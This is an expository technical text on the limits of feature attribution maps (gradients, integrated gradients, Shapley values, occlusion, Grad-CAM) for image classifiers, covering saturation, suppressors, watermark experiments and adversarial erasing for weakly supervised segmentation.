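Occlusion doesn't require access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a patch is the drop in output when the square covers it:

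score of patch = f(image) − f(image with the patch covered)

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". With the square in most other positions, the top answer was still "pomeranian". Another photograph showed a car with text on it. The strongest feature map in the network's last convolutional layer responded to the text, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore not reliable evidence of what determines its output.

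In the two-cue example, replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while replacing x₂ with 0 leaves it at 1. Occlusion also gives (1, 0).

### Shapley values

Occlusion removes one part of the input while everything else stays in place. Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, take every combination of present and absent features into account. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time in random order, and recording how much the expected output changes when feature i appears. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

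φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, d is the number of features, S is any group of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the expected output when the model has only the features in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To calculate v(S), one has to fill in the absent features somehow. A common choice is to draw their values from the data without regard to the features that are present. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call this version Marginal Shapley. (Another version draws values that fit the features already present, and it can give credit to a cue that the model ignores.) With independent draws, the two-cue example has four values:

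- With neither cue present, the expected output is the average of x₁, which is 0.
- With only x₁ present, it is 1.
- With only x₂ present, it is 0, because the draw for x₁ takes no account of x₂.
- With both present, it is 1.

Revealing x₁ adds 1 whether it comes before or after x₂, and revealing x₂ adds nothing in either order, so the map is again (1, 0). The exact calculation needs a value for every possible group of features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so for images the software has to estimate the attributions.

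### The dummy axiom

These methods agree because they all follow the *dummy axiom*, which requires an attribution method to give every dummy feature a score of zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines a *dummy* as a feature whose value never affects the output, whatever values the other features have. Sundararajan and colleagues call the same axiom sensitivity(b).

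*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to a feature that never affects the output. The output's slope with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the integral of the slope is also zero. Similar reasoning applies to the other methods. Covering or revealing such a feature leaves the output unchanged, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero.

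Neither the axiom nor any of the formulas refers to the label, so the map would be (1, 0) whether x₂ matched y with probability 0.5, which is no better than chance, or with probability 1. Marginal Shapley does use the data, but only for how often each value of an absent feature occurs, and x₂ is +1 half the time in either case. A zero in the map therefore does not show whether the cue predicts the class.

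Models that rely on different copies of the same cue, like those in Raskutti and colleagues' example, also get different maps. If x₂ were a perfect copy of x₁, the map for the model g(x) = x₂ would be (0, 1). *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found an effect of this kind across 93,510 comparisons, in which models with equivalent predictions gave substantially different attributions when they belonged to different types, such as decision trees and linear models. Choosing a model for its accuracy therefore also determines which features appear in its explanations.

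A better method of the same kind therefore can't make x₂ appear in the map. A method that obeys the dummy axiom gives x₂ zero, and one that gives it any other score marks something the model doesn't use, so its map isn't faithful. Finer resolution or more accurate sampling would only bring the score closer to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed a kind of uniqueness for integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that other researchers found counterexamples, and then prove corrected versions. The argument here doesn't depend on integrated gradients or Shapley values being the only correct method, because the omission of x₂ requires only the dummy axiom.

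Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model shows the same thing with real data. They trained it on ten measurements from each of 442 patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used lasso regression, a linear method whose penalty on the weights tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. A version of Shapley values that replaces absent features with fixed baseline values gave the other seven a score of zero. Those scores are correct for the model, but they don't show that the seven measurements are unrelated to the disease, because lasso can also drop a measurement when the ones it keeps supply much of the same information.

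In images, the axiom applies to pixels, so an unused cue leaves a gap in the map only if it has pixels of its own, as a tail or a lesion does. If a network recognises a red triangle by its colour alone, its map can still mark the whole triangle, and a reader can't tell from the map that the network ignored the shape.

Being a dummy feature is a stricter condition than being one the model doesn't rely on, because a dummy must have no effect at any value, while the shuffling test uses only values that occur in the data. A network that ignores tails in real photographs might still react to a grey square where the tail should be.

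In Sarpong and Commey's comparison, gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values always satisfy the axiom, while occlusion and Grad-CAM do so only under certain conditions. In occlusion, for example, a grey square over the tail may also cover part of the dog's body, so the tail shares the body's score. *AttributionLab* (2023) reports that several methods designed to satisfy such axioms violate them in practice, so real maps can differ from what the model uses.

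### Whether the map has missed anything

One could object that the map has missed nothing, because it measures contributions to the model's output and x₂ made none. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the disagreement over this the "indirect influence" debate. They point out that if a feature has no effect on the output, a function without it can give exactly the same results, so perhaps the feature shouldn't count as an input at all.

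Sundararajan and Najmi give a practical reason for assigning zero attribution to an unused feature. Suppose fairness requires that a model not use some feature, and the model does not use it. A map that still gave the feature credit would lead an auditor to believe that the model did.

Others in the debate worry about proxies. A lending model that never receives an applicant's race may use the applicant's neighbourhood, which can stand in for race. The faithful score for race is zero, which would falsely reassure an auditor looking for discrimination. Even an auditor may therefore need to know about associations in the data as well as what the model computes.

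The objection is right about the map, but it is a mistake to read the map as a list of evidence for the class. That reading assumes that every marked feature is associated with the class and that every unmarked feature is not. The two-cue example refutes the second assumption, since x₂ scores zero but predicts the label 90 per cent of the time.

An attribution map can also mark a feature that has no association with the target. A method has the *statistical association property* if a non-zero score always indicates such an association. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that many popular methods lack this property, even though people assume it when they use attribution maps for common purposes, including finding faults in models and making scientific discoveries.

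One reason is that models can use *suppressors*, inputs that have no association with the class but help cancel noise in another input. If x₁ were y plus noise and x₂ were that noise alone, the model x₁ − x₂ would recover y exactly. A gradient map would give x₂ as large a score as x₁, although x₂ alone would contain no information about the class. Clark and colleagues argue that purposes like these require knowledge of the causal roles of the features and the target in producing the data, which current attribution methods cannot provide.

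Under some conditions, a map of what the model uses does coincide with a map of the evidence. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, study a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the model's output nearly unchanged when random values replace all the others. They prove that this set contains exactly the class-relevant part of the image if three conditions hold:

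- The model is the best possible predictor.
- The model is robust to the replacement of irrelevant pixels.
- The dataset has a "non-redundant signal", which means that the smallest set of pixels with all the information about the label leaves nothing informative outside it.

The two-cue example does not meet the last condition. The model is the best possible predictor, and x₁ contains all the information about the label, but x₂ is still informative on its own. The smallest set therefore contains only x₁, even though both cues are relevant to the class.

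Bhalla and colleagues note that suboptimal models miss some of the signal in the discriminative parts of the input, and they expect highly accurate models to capture nearly all of it. That is reasonable if the signal is non-redundant, but if it is redundant, an accurate model may still ignore some of it. For example, Shah and colleagues' networks classified every combined image correctly while ignoring the photographs of cars and trucks.

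### Weakly used cues and display thresholds

Many networks use a secondary cue a little instead of ignoring it. Most of these methods are *linear*, so the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. For the model 0.95x₁ + 0.05x₂, gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Marginal Shapley would all give (0.95, 0.05). A cue with a small weight therefore gets a small score, however well it predicts the class.

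Gradient starvation produces small weights of this kind. In the earlier linear model, the bright cue contributed 3.76 to the margin and the faint cue 0.24. With a baseline of zero, those contributions are also the integrated gradients scores, so the faint cue's score is about 6 per cent of the bright cue's. In a gradient map it would be 25 per cent, because the gradient leaves out the size of the cue.

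People may miss such a score, depending on how they process the map. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues discarded every part of the class activation map below 20 per cent of its maximum. With that cut-off, the faint cue in the example would remain in the gradient map but disappear from the integrated gradients map.

Zhou and colleagues then drew the box around the largest connected region remaining. This is sensible for finding one object, but it can remove cues that the model uses heavily. If a classifier relied equally on three separate lesions, the procedure would keep only the largest marked region.

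Simonyan and colleagues selected pixels by rank, treating the 5 per cent with the highest scores as a sample of the object and the 30 per cent with the lowest as a sample of the background. If a dog's face takes up more than 5 per cent of the photograph and its pixels score highest, the object sample will include none of the tail.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* warned in 2013 that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, and it used the colours of sampled foreground and background pixels to extend the marked area to the rest of the object. A dog's tail can reappear this way because it has the same colour as the face, even if the network makes no use of the tail. The result is therefore better evidence of where the dog is than of what the classifier used.

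Colour scales can hide a weak cue even without a cut-off. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter on pixel attribution, describes the usual way of displaying a Grad-CAM map as setting negative values to zero, rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1, and laying the result over the image. In the diabetes model, the weights were 399 for body mass index, 291 for the serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. For a patient whose three measurements are equally far above the baseline in the data's units, blood pressure's score is about 1.2 per cent of the highest score. On a scale with 256 shades, that is about three shades above zero, which few people would notice.

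Rescaling each image separately also makes it hard to compare images. Suppose a dog's face scores 3.76 and its tail 0.24 in a photograph that shows both. The tail is barely visible on the map. In another photograph, where the dog has turned its head away, 0.24 may be the highest score, so the tail appears at full intensity. A viewer might conclude that the network relies on the tail in one photograph and ignores it in the other, although the tail contributes the same amount in both. Using the same colour scale for every image and reporting the raw scores for the regions of interest can prevent this mistake.

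## Telling an ignored cue from one the map failed to mark

When an attribution map leaves a dog's tail blank, the network may be ignoring the tail, or it may be using the tail while the map fails to show it. The map looks the same either way, but a better attribution method could mark the tail only if the network uses it.

### Cues that a network uses and a map misses

A network can respond to one cue so fully that another has nothing left to add. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that computes

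f(z₁, z₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − z₁ − z₂)

Suppose z₁ is 1 if a photograph shows a dog's face and 0 if it doesn't, and z₂ works the same way for the tail. The output is 0 when neither is visible and 1 when either or both are, so the network recognises a dog by whichever of the two it finds. A photograph that shows both is the point (1, 1), where 1 − z₁ − z₂ is −1, the maximum is 0 and the output is 1. The attribution formulas disagree about this photograph:

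- The gradient is zero for both cues, because a small change in either one leaves 1 − z₁ − z₂ below zero and the output at 1.
- Occlusion also gives both cues zero. Covering the face moves the input to (0, 1), where the output is still 1, and covering the tail has the same effect.
- Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each cue one half. Along the line from the baseline to the photograph, the output rises over the first half, with a slope of 1 in each cue, and then stays flat.

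Covering the face and tail together would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the network uses them, yet two of the three maps are blank. This problem is called saturation and occurs when cues are redundant. Redundancy also lets a network ignore a cue without losing accuracy, so in the same datasets a blank area could plausibly mean either that the network ignores the cue or that the map failed to mark it.

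Integrated gradients can also miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose a network needs to see both a face and a tail, and outputs the smaller of their strengths, min(z₁, z₂), with the face at 3 and the tail at 2. Along the straight path from zero to these values, the tail is always the smaller, so it gets the whole output of 2 and the face gets nothing. Occlusion marks both cues, because covering either one lowers the output to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues analysed the same function because the basic version of their method, DeepLIFT, also gives all the credit to the smaller input, and they added a rule to correct this. If one method marks a cue and another leaves it blank, it is worth testing the network directly.

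A network can also rely on the absence of a feature, and a map of an image without that feature can't mark it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. For an image without one, the integrated gradients map marked the other coloured pixels, which raised the score for "no green pixel". The team then computed the map for the same score on an image with a green pixel, and that pixel received a negative attribution. For a brain-scan classifier that outputs "healthy" when it detects no lesion, one would likewise need to compute the map for the "healthy" score on a scan with a lesion.

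These are toy networks, but something similar happens with larger ones trained on photographs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, devised a way to guarantee that a network uses a particular cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that does well on new images must be using the alteration.

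They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them were more than 95 per cent accurate. Almost all the attribution for these networks should have fallen in the altered region, but none of five popular methods consistently put it there. The best method, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, placed on average 69 per cent of its total score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though either one was enough to determine the label.

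### Tests that do not need a map

Several tests measure the network's behaviour instead of using its map. The shuffling test is the most direct, and it can find a cue that occlusion misses. Suppose the network that recognises dogs by face or tail is tested on photographs, half showing dogs with both features visible and half showing cats. Covering the dogs' tails causes no errors, because the network still recognises their faces. Shuffling the tails among all the photographs gives half the cats a dog's tail, so the network calls them dogs and its error rate rises from 0 to 25 per cent.

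Another test is to show the network one cue alone. *AttributionLab* reports a version with two training images, one per class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Either the central or the edge objects were enough to tell the images apart. The trained network classified both images correctly, and the researchers then split each image in two, with one object in each part. The network was 100 per cent accurate with only the edge objects and 50 per cent accurate, the same as guessing, with only the central ones. The researchers concluded that it had completely ignored the central objects.

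That conclusion is likely but goes a little beyond the evidence. With two test images, 50 per cent means that the network gave both central objects the same label. It may still have given them slightly different scores, if removing the edge objects shifted its output towards one class by more than the central objects could offset. Swapping the central objects while leaving the edge objects in place, and comparing the raw outputs, would show whether the central objects affect the scores. The edge objects differed in position as well as shape, which may have made them easier to learn.

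Many benchmarks for attribution maps use synthetic images with known informative objects and assume that an accurate network uses all of them. Such a benchmark would give a low score to a faithful map of this network because the map leaves out the central object. *AttributionLab* avoids this problem by setting the weights of its test networks by hand, so that the pixels each network uses are known.

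A network that can classify images from one cue alone may still use others. Zhou, Booth and colleagues checked an earlier benchmark in which dogs and birds appeared against backgrounds that perfectly matched the label. Its creators had found that a network could classify the images from the background alone, and concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. When Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both.

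If a network fails when an image contains only one cue, that doesn't prove it ignores the cue either. The network that computes min(z₁, z₂) outputs 0 for an image of only a tail, although its output for a whole dog may depend entirely on the tail.

A conflict test uses images whose cues point to different classes, like the earlier test that pastes one class's texture onto another's shape. The losing cue may still have some influence, so the test is more useful for exposing a cue that should have none than for showing that a cue is ignored.

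Hesse and colleagues used it this way on photographs of skin lesions. They added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones, and penalised the network during training for any attribution on the patch. On images like those in training, the network was 92 per cent accurate and only 8 per cent of the attribution fell on the patch, compared with 40 per cent for a network trained without the penalty. But when the team put the patch on malignant images instead of benign ones, accuracy fell to 41 per cent, and the network recognised only 17 per cent of the malignant lesions.

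The network had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. The map for the "benign" score barely showed this, but on a benign image with a patch, the map for the "malignant" score marked the patch as evidence against malignancy. The penalty had trained the network to produce a nearly blank map, so gaps this misleading may be rare in ordinary classifiers.

### Why a decodable cue may still be unused

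Researchers can also train a decoder, a small classifier that tries to recover a cue from activity in the network's hidden layers. If the decoder succeeds, the hidden layers contain information about the cue, but the network may not use it. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, h₁ responding to faces and h₂ to tails, and the output equals h₁. A decoder can detect tails perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ never changes the output.

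Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape even from networks with random weights, so training need not have put the information there for a purpose. A layer of random filters will pass on much of the information in an image.

A decoder can also succeed by reading the wrong cue. If every dog's tail in the data appears with a dog's face, a decoder trained to detect tails may rely on the face instead. To rule this out, researchers need images in which the two cues vary independently. A decoder's failure doesn't show that the network lacks the cue, because the network may encode it in a form too complex for a simple decoder to read.

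Finding out whether the network uses what the decoder found requires changing the relevant activity and seeing whether the output changes. Morwani and colleagues did this by swapping one direction of a network's internal representation between images. Their test was much more informative than decoding alone because the network's own final layers determined the result.

In any test that alters images, the network may also react to the alteration itself. *AttributionLab* measured how much this matters, using a network built to identify the most common colour in an image by counting pixels. In one version, the network responded unpredictably to any colour from outside the dataset, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. The researchers then tried a standard check on attribution maps, which inserts pixels into a blank image in order of their scores and records how the output changes.

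The pixels the network used were known, so the check's ranking of attribution methods could be compared with the true ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 when unfamiliar colours had no effect on the network and 0.02 when they did. Swapping parts between real photographs is probably safer than inserting blank pixels or grey squares, but a dog with another dog's tail may still have a visible seam.

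### The watermark experiment

Maps can also wrongly mark a cue that the network doesn't rely on, as they appeared to do in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. The watermark was linked to the class in one training set, balanced across the classes in another and absent from the third. The team trained 25 networks on each kind of data, using five random splits of the photographs and five sets of starting weights.

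They then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. To score a map, they divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for photographs without the watermark and about 2 for those with it, regardless of which training set the network had learned from.

The table shows what percentage of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive parts. Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. The team tested two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn.

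| Method | Watermark present in the test photograph | Linked or balanced in training | Linked, balanced or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP (ε version) | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP (αβ version) | 54 | 3 | 15 |

The middle column is the most important. Networks trained with linked watermarks relied on them, while balanced watermarks were no help in classification, yet the difference between these two kinds of training explained almost none of the variation. Training explained more when the comparison included networks trained without watermarks, but those networks produced the highest attribution on the watermark, which is the opposite of what detecting reliance would require.

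Two procedures that used no network gave similar results. The watermark's presence explained 39 per cent of the variation when the output of a simple edge detector served as the map, and 51 per cent when the photograph itself did.

The formula for integrated gradients suggests why. A pixel's score is its difference from the baseline multiplied by an average slope. Suppose the baseline is black, coded as 0, and the average slope at some pixel stays at 0.1. If the watermark brightens that pixel from 0.3 to 0.8, its score rises from 0.03 to 0.08, although the network is no more sensitive to it. Clark and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with the colour code inverted, so that bright pixels had low values. The watermarked area then scored lower with the watermark than without it under Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP. Integrated gradients gave the same result, except in networks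 trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave the watermark extra attribution, so brightness can't be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues think those two methods respond more to sharp edges.

A second experiment altered the lightness of whole images, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the linked version, the team darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these images scored 0.97 on similar ones (0.5 is guessing) but only 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class, so they clearly relied on lightness. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more attribution in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra attribution in altered images only if the network had learned to use it.

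### Do maps inherit what a network attends to?

The case against post-hoc maps rests on the assumption that they show only the cues a network uses, so that a network trained to use only the face produces a map of only the face. If so, networks that rely on different cues should produce different maps of the same photograph, but in the watermark experiment the difference was barely detectable. The same methods might therefore mark an ignored tail if it stands out against the background, or leave out a faint lesion that the network does use.

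Integrated gradients still satisfies the dummy axiom, because it gives zero to a pixel that never affects the output, however bright it is. But in a real network, a cue can slightly change the output without affecting accuracy. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image, so a filter that responds to the edge of an ear will probably also respond to the edge of a letter in a watermark.

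The watermark had some effect even on networks that had never seen one. These networks scored 0.90 on photographs without watermarks, 0.87 when half of each class carried the watermark, and 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats did. Part of the attribution may therefore have been correct. This argument is weaker for the networks trained on balanced watermarks, which scored 0.89 in all three conditions, but they may still have used pixels in the watermarked area to cancel out the watermark and detect the animal underneath.

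### Suppressors

Pixels used for cancellation are called suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) describes a disease that raises the level of a marker. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. An attribution method will then mark sex as important, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

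A suppressor can even score higher than the informative input. In the earlier example, x₁ was y plus noise, x₂ was the noise alone, and both got the same gradient score. If the noise in x₁ were three times as strong, the model would have to compute x₁ − 3x₂, and x₂ would score three times as high as x₁.

Wilming and colleagues tested this with images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected the upper left and lower left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners. Linear classifiers could therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The team trained them on 100 datasets at each of several noise levels. Even when the signal was strong enough for near-perfect accuracy, SHAP, LRP and several other methods marked the upper right corner, whose pixels had no association with the class. LRP gave it much more importance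 than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

Shuffling produced the same pattern. This result correctly measures how much the model relies on each input, but a model can rely heavily on an irrelevant input, so the test can't show whether a cue is related to the class. Showing that requires comparing the cue directly with the labels. In these experiments, methods that convert a model's weights into patterns of association largely left out the upper right corner.

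Suppressors also complicate the test of showing a cue alone. A suppressor doesn't predict the class by itself, so a network shown only the suppressor does no better than guessing, even if it relies heavily on the suppressor in complete images. If shuffling a cue lowers accuracy but the network can only guess from the cue alone, it is probably combining the cue with something else.

### Gradients that mark missing features

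Gradient maps can mark a place where the image contains no cue. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images by stacking two blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same in both classes. The digit was equally likely to be in the top or bottom block. Trained networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps marked both blocks, with digit-like shapes over the square pattern.

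The researchers suspected that the gradients were influenced by where digits appeared in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, the marks on the bottom block disappeared.

The function f = t + b, which adds the evidence from the two blocks, shows how this can happen. For an image with a digit only in the top block, t is 1 and b is 0, but the gradient is 1 for both. The map correctly shows that adding a digit to the bottom block would change the output, but it is misleading about why the network classified this image as it did.

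A more flexible network could avoid the problem, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it will. The team trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on inputs with ten positions, five of which could contain the signal. The gradient was equally large at all five, even though each input contained the signal at only one. In networks given adversarial training, which uses examples altered slightly to mislead them, the gradient marked only the position that held the signal.

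For photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative, so the team trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. On two standard photograph collections, when they kept less than about 40 per cent of the pixels, the networks trained on the small-gradient pixels did better.

This comparison is poorly suited to detecting ignored cues. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that, in retraining tests, the original network may use only x₁ even though x₂ is just as informative. A new network will do equally well with either, so the test would score a map that correctly marks x₁ no higher than one that marks x₂. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* acknowledges that its method assumes retrained networks learn the same features as the original. The earlier experiments on simplicity bias show that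 this assumption can fail badly, since networks learned the complex cues once the simple one was gone.

### How far the criticism of maps reaches

One reasonable objection to some of these tests is that Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of each pixel's score. If one pixel in the watermark adds 0.5 to the output and its neighbour subtracts 0.5, the two have no net effect, but an unsigned map marks both. In the retraining comparison, signed gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 performed better than unsigned ones. But many published heat maps are unsigned, so Clark and colleagues' finding still applies to them.

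An attribution method's accuracy also depends on its settings. In *AttributionLab*, integrated gradients failed the accuracy threshold with a black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the true background, an almost black grey. Occlusion improved in the same way, and Grad-CAM passed for features that counted in favour of a class. The paper concludes that finding the right settings for existing methods would be more useful than inventing new methods. But the researchers had built the images and knew the background colour. A photograph of a dog has no obvious baseline value that represents "no tail", and tuning a method until it marks the features one already expects would make it useless for discovering others.

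The range of networks and cues is also narrow. Clark and colleagues used one small convolutional design with the methods' default settings, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues used a single, larger one. A watermark is artificial, sharp-edged and chosen to be conspicuous, so the results may not carry over to cues that blend into their surroundings, such as slight thinning of the cortex. They may not carry over to much larger networks either. Clark and colleagues also couldn't tell how the attribution on the watermark compared with that on the animal, which may have been as high or higher in some photographs.

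Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on networks that are certain to rely on a known cue before interpreting its maps. To interpret a blank area, researchers would also need networks that are certain to ignore the cue. For the dog's tail, they could train one group of networks on photographs where the tail predicts the label and another on photographs where tails have been swapped at random between the classes. If the two groups' maps of the same test photographs don't differ, a blank tail in the original map is no evidence that the classifier ignored it.

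## Photographs and retinal images: erasing the marked region and looking again

Computer vision researchers encountered incomplete maps while working on *semantic segmentation*, the task of labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. Training a network to do this normally requires people to trace the outlines of thousands of objects. Labelling a whole photograph "dog" takes far less work, so many teams trained an ordinary classifier on such labels, used its class activation maps as rough outlines, and trained a segmentation network on those outlines.

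The maps outlined objects poorly. On animals, they often covered the head and left out most of the body. The marked part is the *discriminative region*, the part of an object that a classifier responds to most strongly. Like Bass and colleagues, researchers in this field usually reason that a classifier needs only a little evidence to name the class, so it can learn to rely on the head alone.

Most of these teams tested their methods on Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object, from birds to sofas, with hand-drawn outlines for checking the results. The standard measure is an overlap score called intersection over union:

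score = area inside both the predicted and the true outline ÷ area inside either

If a dog's head makes up 30 per cent of the dog, a map that marks exactly the head scores 30 per cent. A map that marks the whole dog and an equal area of grass scores 50 per cent. Researchers average the score over the 20 kinds of object and the background. A low average can mean that the maps miss parts of objects, mark some of the background, or both.

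### Erasing and retraining

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, tried to recover the missing parts by taking the head away. Their procedure, *adversarial erasing*, has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the photographs and their labels.
2. Compute a class activation map for every label of every training photograph.
3. Erase the pixels that score above a threshold, and fill the hole with the average colour of the training images.
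4. Train the classifier again on the erased photographs.
5. Repeat until no reasonably good classifier can be trained, then merge all the erased regions into one outline.

In their leading example, the first classifier marks a dog's head. After the team erases the head and retrains, the next classifier marks the body. This is close to an experiment on the dog example that Bass and colleagues later used.

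Erasing the marked region can also reveal whole animals that the first map missed. In a photograph of three cows, the first map marked the body of the cow on the right, and the other two cows appeared only after the team erased that region. The first map of a brain scan with several lesions can miss some of them in the same way.

Wei and colleagues scored the regions by training a segmentation network on them and testing it on 1,449 new photographs. The table gives the overlap score in per cent after each round, and the loss the classifier reached on its training images.

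| Rounds merged | Training loss | All classes | Car | Bird | Dog | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 44.9 | 29.2 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 82.6 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 54.5 | 64.1 | 61.6 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 48.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 74.4 |

The team kept the first three rounds and added a second technique, which filters the network's segmentations by its confidence in each class and uses the results as extra training labels. After one more round of training, the system scored 55.0 per cent, then a record for methods that used only image-level labels.

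The loss rose only slightly over the first three rounds, which suggests that the rest of the animal contains plenty of information about the class. But these losses were measured on training images, which a network can memorise. A retrained classifier could also learn from the holes, since a hole in the shape of a horse's head reveals the class. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the overlap score rose. Learning from the holes is harder to rule out, because a network that responded to the edge of a hole would also mark the parts of the animal next to it.

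### When to stop erasing

By the fourth round the average score had fallen by 2.1 points. Wei and colleagues found that when most of the object was gone, the classifier relied on the object's surroundings. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2018) give the example of trains in *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention*. Trains usually run on rails, so a classifier can still label a photograph "train" from the rails after the train has been erased. The best stopping point also varied by class, as the fourth round improved the outlines of cars but made those of birds and dogs worse.

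Later variants had trouble with the same trade-off. *Adversarial complementary learning* combines two classifiers in one network. As *Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention* (2021) describes it, the first classifier's map determines which part of the internal feature maps to erase, and the second classifier trains on what is left. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018) reports that erasing too little did not push the second classifier to use other regions, while erasing too much brought in background. Adding a third classifier did not necessarily help.

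Hou and colleagues tried to keep the maps on the object by setting two thresholds. Their network erases areas that score above 70 per cent of the map's maximum, treats areas below 5 per cent as background, and looks for the rest of the object in between. An extra branch is trained to recognise that the background area contains no object of any class. The method scored 57.3 per cent, against 56.1 for their version of adversarial complementary learning. But the method uses the first map to define the background. If the original classifier ignored a dog's tail completely, the tail would probably score below 5 per cent, and the network would be trained to treat it as background.

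Marking the rails is an error in segmentation, but it is correct if the aim is to find everything that distinguishes photographs of trains. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) prove that these two aims can conflict even if a map gives each patch of an image the true probability that an image containing such a patch shows the class. In their example, the probability that the image shows a duck is 0.8 for the head, 0.7 for the body, 0.4 for water and 0.3 for the feet, because water appears in more photographs of ducks than feet do. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

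Overlap scores are an indirect test of whether a classifier ignores class-relevant cues, because a method can score higher by marking parts of the object that barely help identify its class and lower by marking surroundings that do help.

### Training two networks against each other

Retraining a classifier for every round is slow, and the number of rounds is arbitrary. Stammes, Runia and colleagues (2020), in *Find it if You Can*, replaced the rounds with two networks that train in alternation. The *localiser* classifies the photograph and produces a map. A smooth threshold turns the map into a mask, which removes the marked region from the photograph. The *adversary* then learns to classify what remains. If the localiser marks only the dog's head, the adversary can learn to recognise the body, and this raises the localiser's loss:

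localiser's loss = classification error + α × adversary's score for the erased class + β × average value of the map

The middle term pushes the map to cover everything the adversary could use. The last term stops the localiser from marking the whole photograph.

Without the adversary (α = 0), the outlines covered 58 per cent of the pixels they should have covered (their recall). Their precision was also 58 per cent, so 42 per cent of the pixels they marked were wrong. Missed pixels were therefore only about half of the problem with these maps. At α = 0.05, recall rose to 68 per cent and precision fell to 55 per cent, and the overlap score improved from 41.4 to 43.9. Doubling α raised recall by about one more point but lowered precision by two, and the overlap score fell.

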